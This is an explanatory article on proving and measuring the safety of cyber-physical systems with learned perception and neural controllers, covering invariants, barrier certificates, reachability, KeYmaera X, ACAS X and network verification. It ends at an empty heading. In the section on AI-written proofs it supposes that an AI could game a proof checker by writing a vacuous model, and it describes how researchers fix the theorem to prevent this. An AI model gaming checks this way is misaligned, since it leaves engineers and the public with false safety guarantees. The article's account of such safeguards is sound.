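# Safety guarantees for cyber-physical systems with learned perception: what can be proved, what can only be measured, and how the two combine

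## Control loops, learned components and kinds of guarantee

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process. Cars with automatic braking, aircraft on autopilot and warehouse robots are examples. Engineers have two well-developed ways of showing that such a machine is safe. They can use control theory to work out from the machine's equations of motion how it behaves under a given steering or braking rule, including when its sensors are slightly off. They can also use formal verification, which comes from computer science, to prove mathematically that a design meets a precisely stated requirement in every case that a model of the design allows.

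Both need to know how wrong the sensors can be. The manufacturer of a wheel-speed sensor can state an error bound. But many newer machines get part of their information from a camera and a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on example images rather than from hand-written rules. Nobody can state such a bound for the network. Its estimates are usually good but occasionally far off, and its makers cannot say exactly when they will be. This raises the question of what kind of safety guarantee such a machine can still have, and under what assumptions.

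### The loop and its equation

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped obstacle, which comes into view 60 m ahead. A camera and a neural network estimate the distance ten times a second, and the car covers 2 m between two estimates. Full braking slows the car by 8 m/s every second, so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. A sensible rule is to brake fully as soon as the estimated distance is 27 m or less, and keep braking until the car stops.

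With exact distance estimates, the car starts to brake at 26 m and stops 1 m short of the obstacle. If every estimate is 5 m too long, the car starts to brake when the true distance is 22 m and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s (25 km/h), even though the brakes and the rule work correctly.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write a loop of this kind as one equation:

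x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e)))

It reads most easily from the inside out.

- x(t) is the state at time step t, meaning the quantities that describe the machine at that moment. For the car these are the distance to the obstacle, the speed, and whether the brakes are already on. Ordinary sensors supply the last two, accurately enough to ignore their error.
- e is the environment: light, rain, fog and whatever else affects the image.
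- h is the perception module, the camera together with the network. Its output h(x(t), e) is the estimate that the rest of the system works with.
- g is the controller, here the braking rule. It turns the estimate into a command.
- f is the plant, the physical thing under control. Given the present state and the command, the equations of motion yield the next state, x(t+1).

The next state then goes back into the right-hand side, so engineers call this a closed loop. An error in one estimate changes the command, which changes the car's position and therefore the next image.

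The equation has no term for the image. The function h maps the true state and the weather directly to an estimate, so it covers the whole chain from the scene through the lens to the network's output, and only the last part of that chain is a program that anyone can inspect. Writing h as a function also assumes that the same state in the same environment always gives the same estimate. This holds only if e includes everything else that alters the image, including the colour of the obstacle and the dirt on the lens. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a complete list is hard to draw up, and rely on domain experts to name the most important factors.

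A safety claim starts from a set of unsafe states. For the car, these are the states in which the distance is zero. The reachable set contains every state the system can reach from its starting states, and the system is safe if this set contains no unsafe state. Since reachable sets are often hard to compute exactly, a proof may instead use an invariant, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If an invariant contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe. For the braking car with exact estimates, one such invariant is the set of all states in which the speed is at most 20 m/s and the remaining distance is greater than the stopping distance at the current speed.

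Miao and colleagues use a slightly weaker notion, the control invariant set, which requires only that for each state in the set *some* command keeps the system inside. At 26 m and 20 m/s, braking immediately is such a command, but whether the controller issues it depends on the estimate.

A second example, used in many studies, is an aircraft taxiing system. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. A network uses images from an onboard camera to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways offset from the centre line, and a controller steers by that estimate. The system is safe if the true offset never exceeds a fixed limit, so that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

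### Why the camera network resists proof

If h were exact, or had a reasonable error bound, both examples would be textbook problems. There are three obstacles to the obvious approach of proving such a bound.

One difficulty is size. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2020) gives figures for a braking system much like the one above: networks of up to 60 million parameters, and colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. There are 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible images of that format, a number with more than four million digits. Mitra and colleagues put the largest networks at billions of parameters and judge that this rules out formal verification for most realistic, state-of-the-art networks. Still, size looks like the least fundamental of the three difficulties, because better algorithms and faster computers would reduce it but would not help with the other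 two.

The second obstacle is that nobody can write down what the network should compute. Seshia and colleagues describe formal verification as taking a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. For a pedestrian detector, the property would have to state which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian, and no such definition exists for pedestrians or for lanes. A vision program written by hand would have the same problem. Instead of a definition, developers have labelled images, which specify the right answer only for those images.

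Mitra and colleagues use the lane example to explain a partial solution. We can precisely require that the estimated distance from the lane centre be close to the true distance, even though describing lane markings by the colour of pixels is hopeless. However, analysing the network alone cannot establish that it meets this requirement, because the requirement relates the estimate to the true state of the world, which is not an input of the network. Perception contracts build on this idea by stating which estimates are acceptable for each true state.

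The third obstacle is light and weather. Miao and colleagues simulated 54 scenarios of following a car along a lane. All 54 ended safely when the controller received exact measurements. When the measurements came from an object detector and a lane detector, both existing networks that they had fine-tuned on images from the simulator, only the nine scenarios under a clear sky ended safely. They chose the other weather conditions to be extreme, so 45 failures in 54 is not an estimate of how often such a system fails on the road. The results do show that a control loop can be unsafe even when its controller works well, and that weather alone can make the difference.

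A proof therefore needs a model of the environment, and Seshia and colleagues point out that the usual ways of building one work poorly for these systems. The traditional approach is to let the environment do anything within wide limits. This is cautious, but for traffic or weather the limits have to be so wide that the analysis reports many accidents that would never happen. The alternative is to assign probabilities to what the environment does, but these have to be estimated from data, and any error in the estimates carries over to the result.

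### Kinds of guarantee

Mitra and colleagues sort the published methods by the guarantee each gives for the whole system: non-probabilistic, probabilistic, statistical, or enforced at run time. The non-probabilistic group includes both proofs that model the perception module and proofs that only assume something about it. Separating these gives five kinds of guarantee, listed below from strongest to weakest.

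A *worst-case proof* covers every case that the model allows. For the car, it would show that, starting 60 m away at 20 m/s, in any light and weather within the operating domain (the conditions for which its makers claim safety), the car never touches the obstacle. If the proof covers the whole closed loop, including the learned components, it is full verification. The proof method must be sound. IEC (2024), a technical specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission, explains that one kind of program analysis is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. But soundness is always relative to the model. On a wet road the car may brake at only 5 m/s², which increases its stopping distance from 25 m to 40 m. A proof that assumes the shorter distance is still correct for its model, but it does not apply to the car on that road.

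A *conditional proof* has the form "if the assumption holds, the system is safe". For example, if the distance estimate is never more than 5 m too long, moving the braking threshold from 27 m to 32 m is enough to prove the car safe, without knowing how the network works. This replaces an intractable question about the network with a question about one number. But if the estimate is 8 m too long on one foggy morning, the proof does not apply to that morning, so it can't even show that the car is nearly safe. The value of a conditional proof depends on the support for its assumption, which can range from another proof to a guess.

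A *probabilistic bound* limits the probability of an unsafe state, for instance to one collision in 10,000 approaches. Mitra and colleagues describe how researchers compute such figures for the taxiing aircraft. The researchers run the network on a representative set of images and count how often it returns each estimate for each true position. They use these frequencies as the probabilities in a model of the whole loop, and a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the chance that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. Because the frequencies come from a finite sample, the more careful studies add confidence intervals.

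A simple model of this type has a weakness: it draws a new error independently at every step. If the car's network misses the obstacle in 1% of images, the probability of ten misses in a row under this model is 10⁻²⁰. In fog, however, a single cause can produce all ten misses, which span one second, or 20 m of road.

A *statistical test result* needs no model of perception. Testers run the complete system many times, in simulation or on a track, and count failures. If 3,000 approaches pass without a collision, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a collision is below about one in 1,000 per approach, but only if the test runs were independent draws from the conditions the car will meet in use. Testing works on full-scale systems, however large the network. But the result does not explain why the car stopped in time, so it carries over poorly to a new camera, a retrained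 network or another country.

With a *runtime override*, a monitor watches the running system and hands control to a simpler fallback when it detects danger, for example by braking when a radar reports an obstacle within 27 m. Seshia and colleagues expect that some situations will always lack a provable guarantee, and conclude that such techniques must play a crucial role. An override comes last because on its own it provides a reaction but doesn't guarantee the outcome, since the trigger may come too late or not at all. If the trigger depends on the same camera as the controller, the same fog can make both fail. An override with a reliable trigger and a fallback that has been proved safe is much stronger, but that strength comes from the proof and from the evidence that the trigger is reliable.

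The order ranks the claims by their logical form and is a poor guide to how much to trust a particular car. A worst-case proof for a very simple camera model under a clear sky may well be weaker evidence that the car is safe than a few thousand fairly conducted test drives in November weather.

### Two meanings of "semi-formal"

Miao and colleagues aim for "semi-formal safety guarantees". They don't define the term, but the structure of their paper makes it clear enough that they mean a proof about the system that rests on at least one assumption supported only by data. This is a special case of the conditional proof. They prove that the system stays within its invariant if the real perception module conforms to its contract, that is, always returns an estimate that the contract permits. They have only data to support this condition, and on scenarios outside the training data it held in 91.2%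 of cases, whereas the theorem needs it to hold in all of them. They also use simulated runs to support the premise that the controller is safe under exact measurements.

Safety engineers have used "semi-formal" for much longer, and in a different sense. The term appears in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and in ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018), its adaptation to road vehicles. An early text of the software part of IEC 61508 (IEC, 1997) already has a table of "semi-formal methods". There the term describes a design notation with a fixed syntax but a partly open meaning. ASAM's *Safety Concept Description Language* (2021), a graphical language for showing which part of a vehicle meets which safety requirement, is labelled a "semi-formal notation" in this sense.

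The standard example is UML, a family of diagram types for software design. Its rules define which diagrams are well formed, but a UML description need not have one precise meaning, as *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on improving IEC 61508, points out. Two engineers may therefore read the same diagram and build different things. *An Institutional Framework for Heterogeneous Formal Development in UML* (2014) attributes the problem to the language's specification, which explains nine sub-languages separately and informally and links them mostly through their syntax.

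The gap can be small. *(User-friendly) formal requirements verification in the context of ISO26262* (Makartetskiy, Marchetto and colleagues, 2020) found only a few open points, such as how a state machine receives events, in the behavioural diagrams of SysML, a relative of UML for whole systems that is common in the car industry. Translating the diagrams into a mathematical language settled these points, and a program could then check the requirements automatically.

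The two uses of "semi-formal" differ in what is missing. A statement in a semi-formal notation is not yet precise enough to prove. The guarantee of Miao and colleagues is stated precisely and proved completely, but one of its premises may not be true of a real camera in real weather. *VALU3S Vocabulary* (Smrčka, 2022), a glossary for a European research project on testing automated systems, adds a third use. It defines semi-formal analysis as structured evaluation that does *not* result in a mathematical proof, which would exclude the theorem of Miao and colleagues.

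The older vocabulary also developed around open-loop systems, which turn inputs into outputs. According to *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022), ISO 26262 lists formal methods for software architecture and software units, which engineers typically treat as open-loop systems. The standard makes no recommendation on formal methods for feedback systems, in which the output comes back as the next input.

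## Stating the safety claim and proving the loop safe with exact sensing

Suppose for now that the camera and the network have no errors, so the controller always has the true distance to the obstacle. The loop then consists of equations of motion and a hand-written braking rule, and existing proof methods can handle both.

### Writing down the claim

Engineers must first supply the three inputs that Seshia and colleagues name: system, environment and property. In the braking example, the system is a car travelling at v = 20 m/s whose controller decides every T = 0.1 s whether to hold the speed or brake fully until the next decision. The environment is a level road with one stationary obstacle, which comes into view 60 m ahead. The property is that the distance d to the obstacle never reaches zero.

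The model also needs a braking figure that holds for every car and every day the proof covers. The 8 m/s² used so far is what a car in good condition achieves on a dry road. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer model a car approaching a stationary obstacle and add an unknown but bounded disturbance to the commanded acceleration. If worn tyres and a heavy load can reduce braking by at most 2 m/s², the guaranteed braking is b = 6 m/s², and the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 25 m to 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m.

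Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, makes the claim precise. Its operator G means "at every moment from now on". Let O stand for the operating conditions: a level road, a stationary obstacle that comes into view at 60 m, a speed of at most 20 m/s, and brakes that deliver at least 6 m/s². The claim is then

G O → G (d > 0)

In words: in every run throughout which the operating conditions hold, the distance to the obstacle is greater than zero at every moment.

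The left half is the operating domain. Without it the claim is false, because on ice that allows only 1 m/s² the car would need 200 m to stop. If the domain is too narrow, such as only empty roads, the claim is true but nearly worthless. A monitor has to check separately, during the drive, whether the conditions hold.

The right half also has a gap, because a car that never leaves the garage satisfies it. Requiring the car to eventually reach its destination takes a second property, and properties of this kind can be harder to prove.

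The claim covers every run. A weaker claim would be that d stays above zero with probability at least p per run. Fulton and Platzer argue against this where a worst-case analysis is possible. They see no safe argument for ignoring a disturbance that occurs with probability 5%, because it may still occur at some point in a long drive. If the probability is 5% per run and runs are independent, the disturbance has a 99.4% chance of occurring at least once in 100 runs. Even a low collision rate per run can mean many collisions across a fleet. If one approach in 10,000 ends in a collision, 100,000 cars that each make ten approaches a day would have 100 collisions a day on average.

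However, a worst-case claim has to exclude cases in which no controller could help, such as a pedestrian who steps out 5 m ahead, and it gives no estimate of how often those cases occur. A car in traffic therefore seems to need both a worst-case claim about what the car can control and a probabilistic claim about how often the assumptions fail.

An operating domain can also contain many different arrangements of obstacles. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, by Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, verifies a drone's mission over a whole family of such arrangements at once. It uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetical constraints. The model describes the mission as a series of steps through a bounded space, with a battery that runs down, and lets the obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits vary within stated bounds. The solver searches for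 a permitted arrangement, together with a flight, that violates the mission's requirements. If it finds one, the engineers have a concrete counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the mission meets its requirements in every arrangement within the bounds, which no finite number of simulated flights could show. The result does not cover a site with more obstacles than the model allows, and it concerns the mission plan rather than the details of flight.

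The same kind of query works for the car. We can ask the solver for a speed of at most 20 m/s and a braking rate of at least 6 m/s² that give a stopping distance above 60 m. No such pair exists. If the lower bound on braking drops to 3 m/s², the solver can return 20 m/s and 3 m/s², which give a stopping distance of 66.7 m.

### An invariant for the braking car

An invariant proves safety without following any particular run. For the car, a suitable one is again the set of states in which the distance is greater than the stopping distance:

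d > v²/2b

At 20 m/s, this means more than 33.3 m. The simpler condition d > 0 is not an invariant, because a car 1 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies it and crashes a twentieth of a second later. Finding an invariant usually means strengthening the safety property until the system preserves it, which is the creative part of the proof.

The controller decides only every 0.1 s, so it needs a reserve for the distance that the car covers before the next decision. It may hold the speed for one more period only if

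d > v²/2b + vT

which is 33.3 + 2 = 35.3 m at 20 m/s. Otherwise it must brake.

The car starts inside the invariant, since 60 m is more than 33.3 m. The invariant contains no collision, because d is greater than v²/2b, which is never negative. It remains to show that neither of the controller's choices can take the car out of the invariant.

If the controller holds the speed, then after a time s of at most T the speed is still v and the distance is d − vs. This distance is at least d − vT, which is greater than v²/2b by the controller's condition, so the car is still inside.

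*Braking.* After braking at rate b for a time s, the speed is v − bs and the distance is d − vs + bs²/2. The stopping distance at the new speed is

(v − bs)²/2b = v²/2b − vs + bs²/2

Subtracting this from the new distance leaves d − v²/2b, the margin the car had before it braked. A positive margin therefore stays positive during braking, and it remains constant once the car has stopped. If the brakes are stronger than b, the margin grows during braking.

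That completes the proof. In the example run, the car holds its speed at 60 m, 58 m and so on down to 36 m, which is still more than 35.3 m. At the next decision it is at 34 m and brakes. With the guaranteed 6 m/s², it stops 0.67 m short of the obstacle. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops 9 m short, so the guarantee makes most cars brake earlier than they need to.

The algebra used the symbols v, b and T rather than their values, so it holds for any speed, braking rate and decision period. Fulton and Platzer also let the car accelerate between decisions. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s², it may cover 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s by the next decision. It then needs 36.0 m to stop instead of 35.3 m.

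### Barrier certificates

The braking proof solved the equations of motion, which is impossible for many nonlinear systems. A barrier certificate proves safety without solving them. Engineers look for a function B of the state that is at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one, then show that B cannot fall below zero along any motion of the system. For the car, B = d − v²/2b works if B must stay strictly positive, because B is zero when the car is at rest against the obstacle, and that state counts as unsafe. While the car brakes at a rate β, B changes at the rate v(β/b − 1), which is not negative if β is at least b. While the car holds its speed, B falls at the rate v, and the reserve vT in the controller's condition covers that fall.

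For systems in continuous time, it can be enough to show that B rises at the boundary, where B = 0. Showing only that B does not fall there is too weak. For example, suppose a point moves with x′ = −1 and negative values of x are unsafe. If B = x³, its rate of change is −3x², which is zero at the boundary, yet the point still crosses into the unsafe region. The car with exactly 6 m/s² of braking also fails the boundary test, because its B is constant. The proof for the car needs a different condition, that B does not fall anywhere while the car brakes.

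Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, work through an example that would be awkward to solve directly. Two equations, containing a cosine and a cube, describe a point moving in a plane. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). An AI model proposed a control rule together with the certificate B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside it. The conditions then come down to four checks:

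- The control commands stay within their limits.
- The starting disc lies inside the unit circle.
- The unsafe disc lies outside it (its nearest point is about 1.83 from the origin).
- Everywhere on the circle, B rises, so the motion points inwards.

SMT solvers settled the first three. The fourth contains the cosine, and the only solver that could accept it timed out after 30 seconds. An AI agent then proved it on the third attempt in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. On the circle, B rises at a rate of at least 0.3.

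A certificate is only as sound as the check behind it, and many programs relax the conditions they check, for instance by leaving out a small region around the origin or accepting an answer within a numerical tolerance. Cao and colleagues ran five tools on the 51 benchmark systems that at least one of them could handle. The tools verified 19 systems under the conditions each tool used. When these 19 were rechecked under the exact conditions, 11 passed, four were undecided and four failed.

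### Computing the reachable set

Unlike invariant proofs, reachability tools follow the system forward in time, tracking a whole set of states instead of a single one. Suppose the car starts between 59 and 60 m from the obstacle, at a speed between 19 and 20 m/s, and holds its speed whenever the rule allows. After one period, the distance is between 57 m (nearest start, fastest car) and 58.1 m (farthest start, slowest car). The tool stores these ranges as a box of distances and speeds, then repeats the step.

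After twelve periods the box covers distances from 35 to 37.2 m. Some of its states require braking and others still allow the car to go on, so the tool splits the box and follows both parts. It continues until the car has stopped in every part, which happens less than five seconds after the start. If none of the boxes contains a collision, the system is safe.

The boxes are deliberately too large. They contain combinations of distance and speed that no real run produces, but the method is sound because they never omit a state that a run can reach. The drawback is that the tool can't confirm that the system in this example is safe, even though the algebra has just proved it. A car just over 35.3 m from the obstacle is allowed to continue and then stops just short of it, so any outward rounding makes the box overlap the collision states. Adding a metre to the braking condition would leave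 room for the rounding.

How far the method reaches depends mainly on the equations. It can handle large linear systems, such as a benchmark described by Althoff (2026) that models a beam clamped at one end and has between 200 and 2,000 dimensions. Nonlinear equations are harder. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes that year's round of a friendly competition on them, in which six tools took part and there were seven benchmark problems. The method is also limited by time. Numerical tools are effective over short periods but lose precision over longer ones and struggle when a system may run for ever, according to *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026). In the 2025 competition, a problem based on a standard model of predators and prey covered only 3.64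 units of time. This limit hardly matters for a car that stops within seconds, but an invariant seems the better choice for a lane-keeping system that runs for hours.

### Theorem proving for hybrid systems

The car's speed changes continuously, while its controller switches between two modes. Engineers call such a mixture a hybrid system. Differential dynamic logic is a language for stating and proving facts about such systems, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for it. In this language the whole braking example fits into four lines:

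```
v ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ d > v²/2b  →
[{ ( ?(d > v²/2b + vT); a := 0  ∪  a := −b );
   t := 0;
   { d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T } }*]  d > 0
```

The first line gives the starting conditions, and the second is the controller. The question mark denotes a test, and a run continues only if the test succeeds. The ∪ denotes a free choice, so the controller may set the acceleration a to −b in any case, or to zero if the test succeeds. The third line resets a clock. In the fourth, primes mark rates of change, and the conditions after & let the motion continue for at most T and only while the speed is not negative, since brakes do not push a car backwards. The star repeats the program any number of times. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", so the whole formula means that from any permitted start, the distance is greater than zero after every run.

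Leaving the controller a free choice where a real car would have a fixed rule makes the theorem more useful. It covers every controller that brakes at least as often as the condition demands, including one that starts braking at 40 m for the passengers' comfort. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) turns this into a general way of reusing proofs. If a new design can reach only states that the old design could also reach, the old safety proof carries over. The method lets an engineer prove this relation for the changed part alone, without proving the whole system safe again.

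The user supplies the invariant d > v²/2b, and the prover reduces the loop to showing, as above, that the invariant holds at the start, that each round preserves it, and that it implies d > 0. A small kernel checks every step, so a bug in the much larger proof-search code cannot produce a false theorem. However, KeYmaera X relies on outside programs for the remaining arithmetic (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*), and the user has to trust those too. A verified replacement is under development.

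No program can find such proofs in every case, because the problem Fulton and Platzer address, proving safety for arbitrary control programs, is undecidable. Mitsch and colleagues measured how much KeYmaera X can prove without human help. Of eight larger case studies on trains, aircraft and robots, it proved five automatically and all eight with an expert's proof script. Of 141 problems with nonlinear motion, it proved 85 automatically, up from 59 a year earlier.

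### A proof about a real system: ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, which warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its advice comes mainly from an enormous table of scores that a computer optimised to make collisions and unnecessary alerts rare, so there is no written set of rules that a person could check by reading.

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) therefore describes a safe region for each piece of advice instead of trying to prove the table correct directly. The region is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice avoids a collision, defined as coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of the other aircraft. For "climb at 1,500 ft/min", for example, the slowest response that still counts as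 following the advice traces a curve and then a straight line. The other aircraft is safe if it stays clear of the space around and above that path.

They used KeYmaera, the forerunner of KeYmaera X, to prove that no collision occurs as long as every piece of advice comes from inside its safe region. The theorem has the same form as the one for the car, with starting conditions, a repeated program and a property that holds after every run.

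Finally, a program checked 648,591,384,375 points of the table against the safe regions. With an assumed pilot reaction time of three seconds, the table's advice lay outside the safe region at 2.3% of the points, about 15 billion, although better advice existed. The other 97.7% include points from which no advice would have been safe.

In one counterexample, a pilot is about to climb safely past the other aircraft's altitude. The table's advice is "do not climb", the pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two aircraft collide. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving that component. Some counterexamples are not real faults, because the model assumes that the pilot follows the same advice forever, whereas ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later. The check covered only the table's grid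 points, not the interpolated values between them.

The result therefore doesn't prove that ACAS X is safe, but it offers a useful way to divide the work. People prove once which actions are safe in which states, and a computer then checks the controller's actual choices against those actions. This approach also suits other controllers whose logic nobody can read, including neural ones.

### When the model is wrong

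Suppose the road is so wet that the brakes deliver only 3 m/s². The stopping distance from 20 m/s is then 66.7 m, more than the 60 m at which the obstacle comes into view. Even a car that braked at first sight would hit the obstacle at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). The proved controller, which still assumes 6 m/s², starts braking only when the car is 34 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at 14 m/s (50 km/h).

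The algebra is correct, but the braking case assumed a rate of at least b = 6 m/s², which keeps the margin d − v²/2b constant or makes it grow. At 3 m/s² the margin shrinks, initially by 10 m per second, so the car uses up the 0.67 m it has when braking begins in less than a tenth of a second.

The theorem leaves the braking deceleration b as a symbol, so the claim is easy to correct once the right value is known. With b = 3 the invariant requires more than 66.7 m at the start, so the theorem does not apply to a car at 20 m/s. At 18 m/s (65 km/h) the stopping distance is 54 m and the condition for going on requires 55.8 m, both within the available 60 m. The makers could claim safety up to 72 km/h on a dry road and up to 65 km/h on a wet one. They would then have to show that braking on a wet road never falls below 3 m/s², which no proof about the loop can establish.

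The ACAS X proof assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. Jeannin and colleagues defend this assumption on the ground that most aircraft do so most of the time, but it is doubtful for an aircraft on a collision course, whose pilot has good reason to turn or climb. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) instead treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may choose any manoeuvre within limits, and proves under which conditions the first pilot can always avoid a collision.

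The proof must still assume limits on the other aircraft, because no strategy is certain to avoid an aircraft that can outmanoeuvre the first one. A better model can replace an implausible assumption with a milder one, but every proof of this kind keeps some assumption about the world that only observation can support. Jeannin and colleagues also assume that the first aircraft has perfect estimates of all positions and speeds, an assumption that matters even more for a car with a camera.

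### Proofs written by AI

Expert time used to be the main burden of these methods, but the amount needed is falling quickly because AI now writes very long machine-checked proofs. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified an AI-written proof of 17 million lines. Earlier that year, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) listed a proof of about 200,000 lines, on the densest packing of spheres, as an example of large scale.

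AI models have far fewer public proofs to learn from for hybrid systems than for mathematics. Even so, Kabra and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, to write proofs for KeYmaera X. They chose five hard problems, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. The cooling system proof had taken a human expert three days. The model proposes a proof script, KeYmaera X runs it, and the model summarises what went wrong before trying again. With the model, KeYmaera X solved all five problems, none of which it solved alone. Eight attempts at a problem cost at most $15.60.

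Work on barrier certificates has developed in the same way. In *BarrierBench* (2025), language models propose certificates and SMT solvers check them. Cao and colleagues added Lean for the conditions that the solvers cannot settle, and verified 81 of 105 systems in two and a half hours. A single proposal without feedback was enough for 63 systems. Bad proposals do not compromise soundness, because a certificate is accepted only when a solver or Lean has confirmed every condition.

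When proofs take little work, a team can prove its design again after every revision, or try ten invariants where it once had time for only one. It can also drop simplifications it made only to keep the proof short, such as assuming that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. Somebody still has to decide what to prove. In *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), AI agents invent protocols that keep networked computers in agreement and prove them correct in Lean, a job that could take people several months, but experts define the safety properties beforehand.

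A small error in stating the property can void the safety guarantee. If the developers measure d from the camera behind the windscreen, and the front bumper is 1.5 m further forward, the theorem d > 0 still holds when the car hits the obstacle. In the example run, the camera stops 0.67 m short of the obstacle, after the bumper has already hit it.

Faulty models are just as easy to write, and some of them make the proof easier. Suppose someone adds d > 0 to the conditions after & in the car's program, perhaps because a car cannot drive through an obstacle. The modelled motion then ends before any collision, so the theorem is true for every controller, including one that never brakes. Prebet and Platzer describe a subtler case. An engineer introduces a new variable x and adds two harmless-looking instructions, which test that x is 0 and then set it to 1. Inside a loop, the test fails in the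 second round and the run ends there. A safety proof for that model covers only one round of control, although the real machine keeps running after that round.

An AI that searches for any proof the checker will accept could well choose such a model if it is also allowed to write the model. Cao and colleagues guard against this by fixing the definitions and the theorem, so that the agent can write only the proof. When an AI also translates an informal statement into Lean, the checker can verify only part of the work. *AIProver* (2026) sets four requirements for such a translation. Lean can certify two of them, that the proof is formally correct and has no gaps, and a separate judge has to assess the other two.

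The most important modelling decision for the car, which is easy to overlook, is to use the same variable d in the controller's test and the equation of motion in the four-line program. With a camera, the controller tests the network's estimate of the distance, while the car's motion changes the true distance. If the estimate is 5 m too long, the controller lets the car continue at 20 m/s when the obstacle is 31 m away, although the car needs 33.3 m to stop. KeYmaera X still accepts the proof because the model uses d for both distances.

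## Verifying a neural network controller inside the loop

Suppose the car's makers replace the hand-written braking rule with a small neural network, perhaps because one trained on good drivers brakes more smoothly. Every 0.1 s, the network receives the exact distance d and speed v and returns a braking command. It has only two inputs, whereas a network that reads camera images may have 1.8 million. Full verification often succeeds for controllers this small.

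The earlier braking proof covers a controller that brakes fully once d ≤ v²/2b + vT and may hold its speed at greater distances. Gentle braking at those distances is also safe, because the car then covers less ground and ends up slower. The proof therefore carries over to any network that never accelerates and that commands full braking whenever d ≤ v²/2b + vT, which at 20 m/s means at every distance up to 35.3 m. Testing individual pairs of distance and speed cannot establish that a network meets these conditions, because there are infinitely many pairs. A verifier has to bound the network's output over the whole region at once.

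### Bounding the output of a network

Many networks are built from units that compute ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit is active when its z is positive. Here is a network with two units, whose inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 3. Bound propagation carries ranges through the network from the inputs to the output, and its simplest form uses intervals. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit returns a value between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. The two units cannot both return 2, because the first does so only if x₂ = −1 and the second only if x₂ = 1, but interval propagation bounds each unit separately and misses this.

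Splitting on which units are active solves the problem, because the network is linear within each case:

- Both units active: y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- Only the first active: y = x₁ − x₂, at most 2.
- Only the second active: y = x₁ + x₂, at most 2.
- Neither active: y = 0.

So y never exceeds 2, and the claim holds. But two units give four cases, and 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, point out that verifying even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network probably doesn't exist.

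Better bounds can make many splits unnecessary. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1. Replacing both units with this line gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The lines are expressed in terms of the inputs, so x₂ cancels and a single pass proves the claim. A stricter claim, such as y ≤ 2.5, needs both techniques. The verifier first splits on the first unit. If that unit is inactive, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 2, which proves the claim for that branch. If it is active, the line for the second unit still gives only y ≤ 3, so the verifier splits again, and both new cases give y ≤ 2. This takes three cases instead of four. The procedure is called branch-and-bound, and on a large network it finishes only if most branches are settled after few splits. If the verifier finds an input that violates the claim, it returns that input as a counterexample.

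α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, works this way on graphics processors. It optimises the lines to tighten the bounds and builds the splits into the bound calculation.

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can also split the input ranges. Splitting both input ranges of the small network at zero produces four squares. Interval arithmetic alone then gives y ≤ 3 in the two squares where x₁ is positive and y ≤ 1 in the other two. Halving every range for a camera image with 1.8 million colour values would produce 2^1,800,000 parts.

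Progress has been fast in verifying ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft from the same family as ACAS X. It consists of 45 networks with 300 units each, which choose a turn advisory from five numbers describing the encounter. The first verification runs took between seconds and days per question, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 s each.

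### Following the loop step by step

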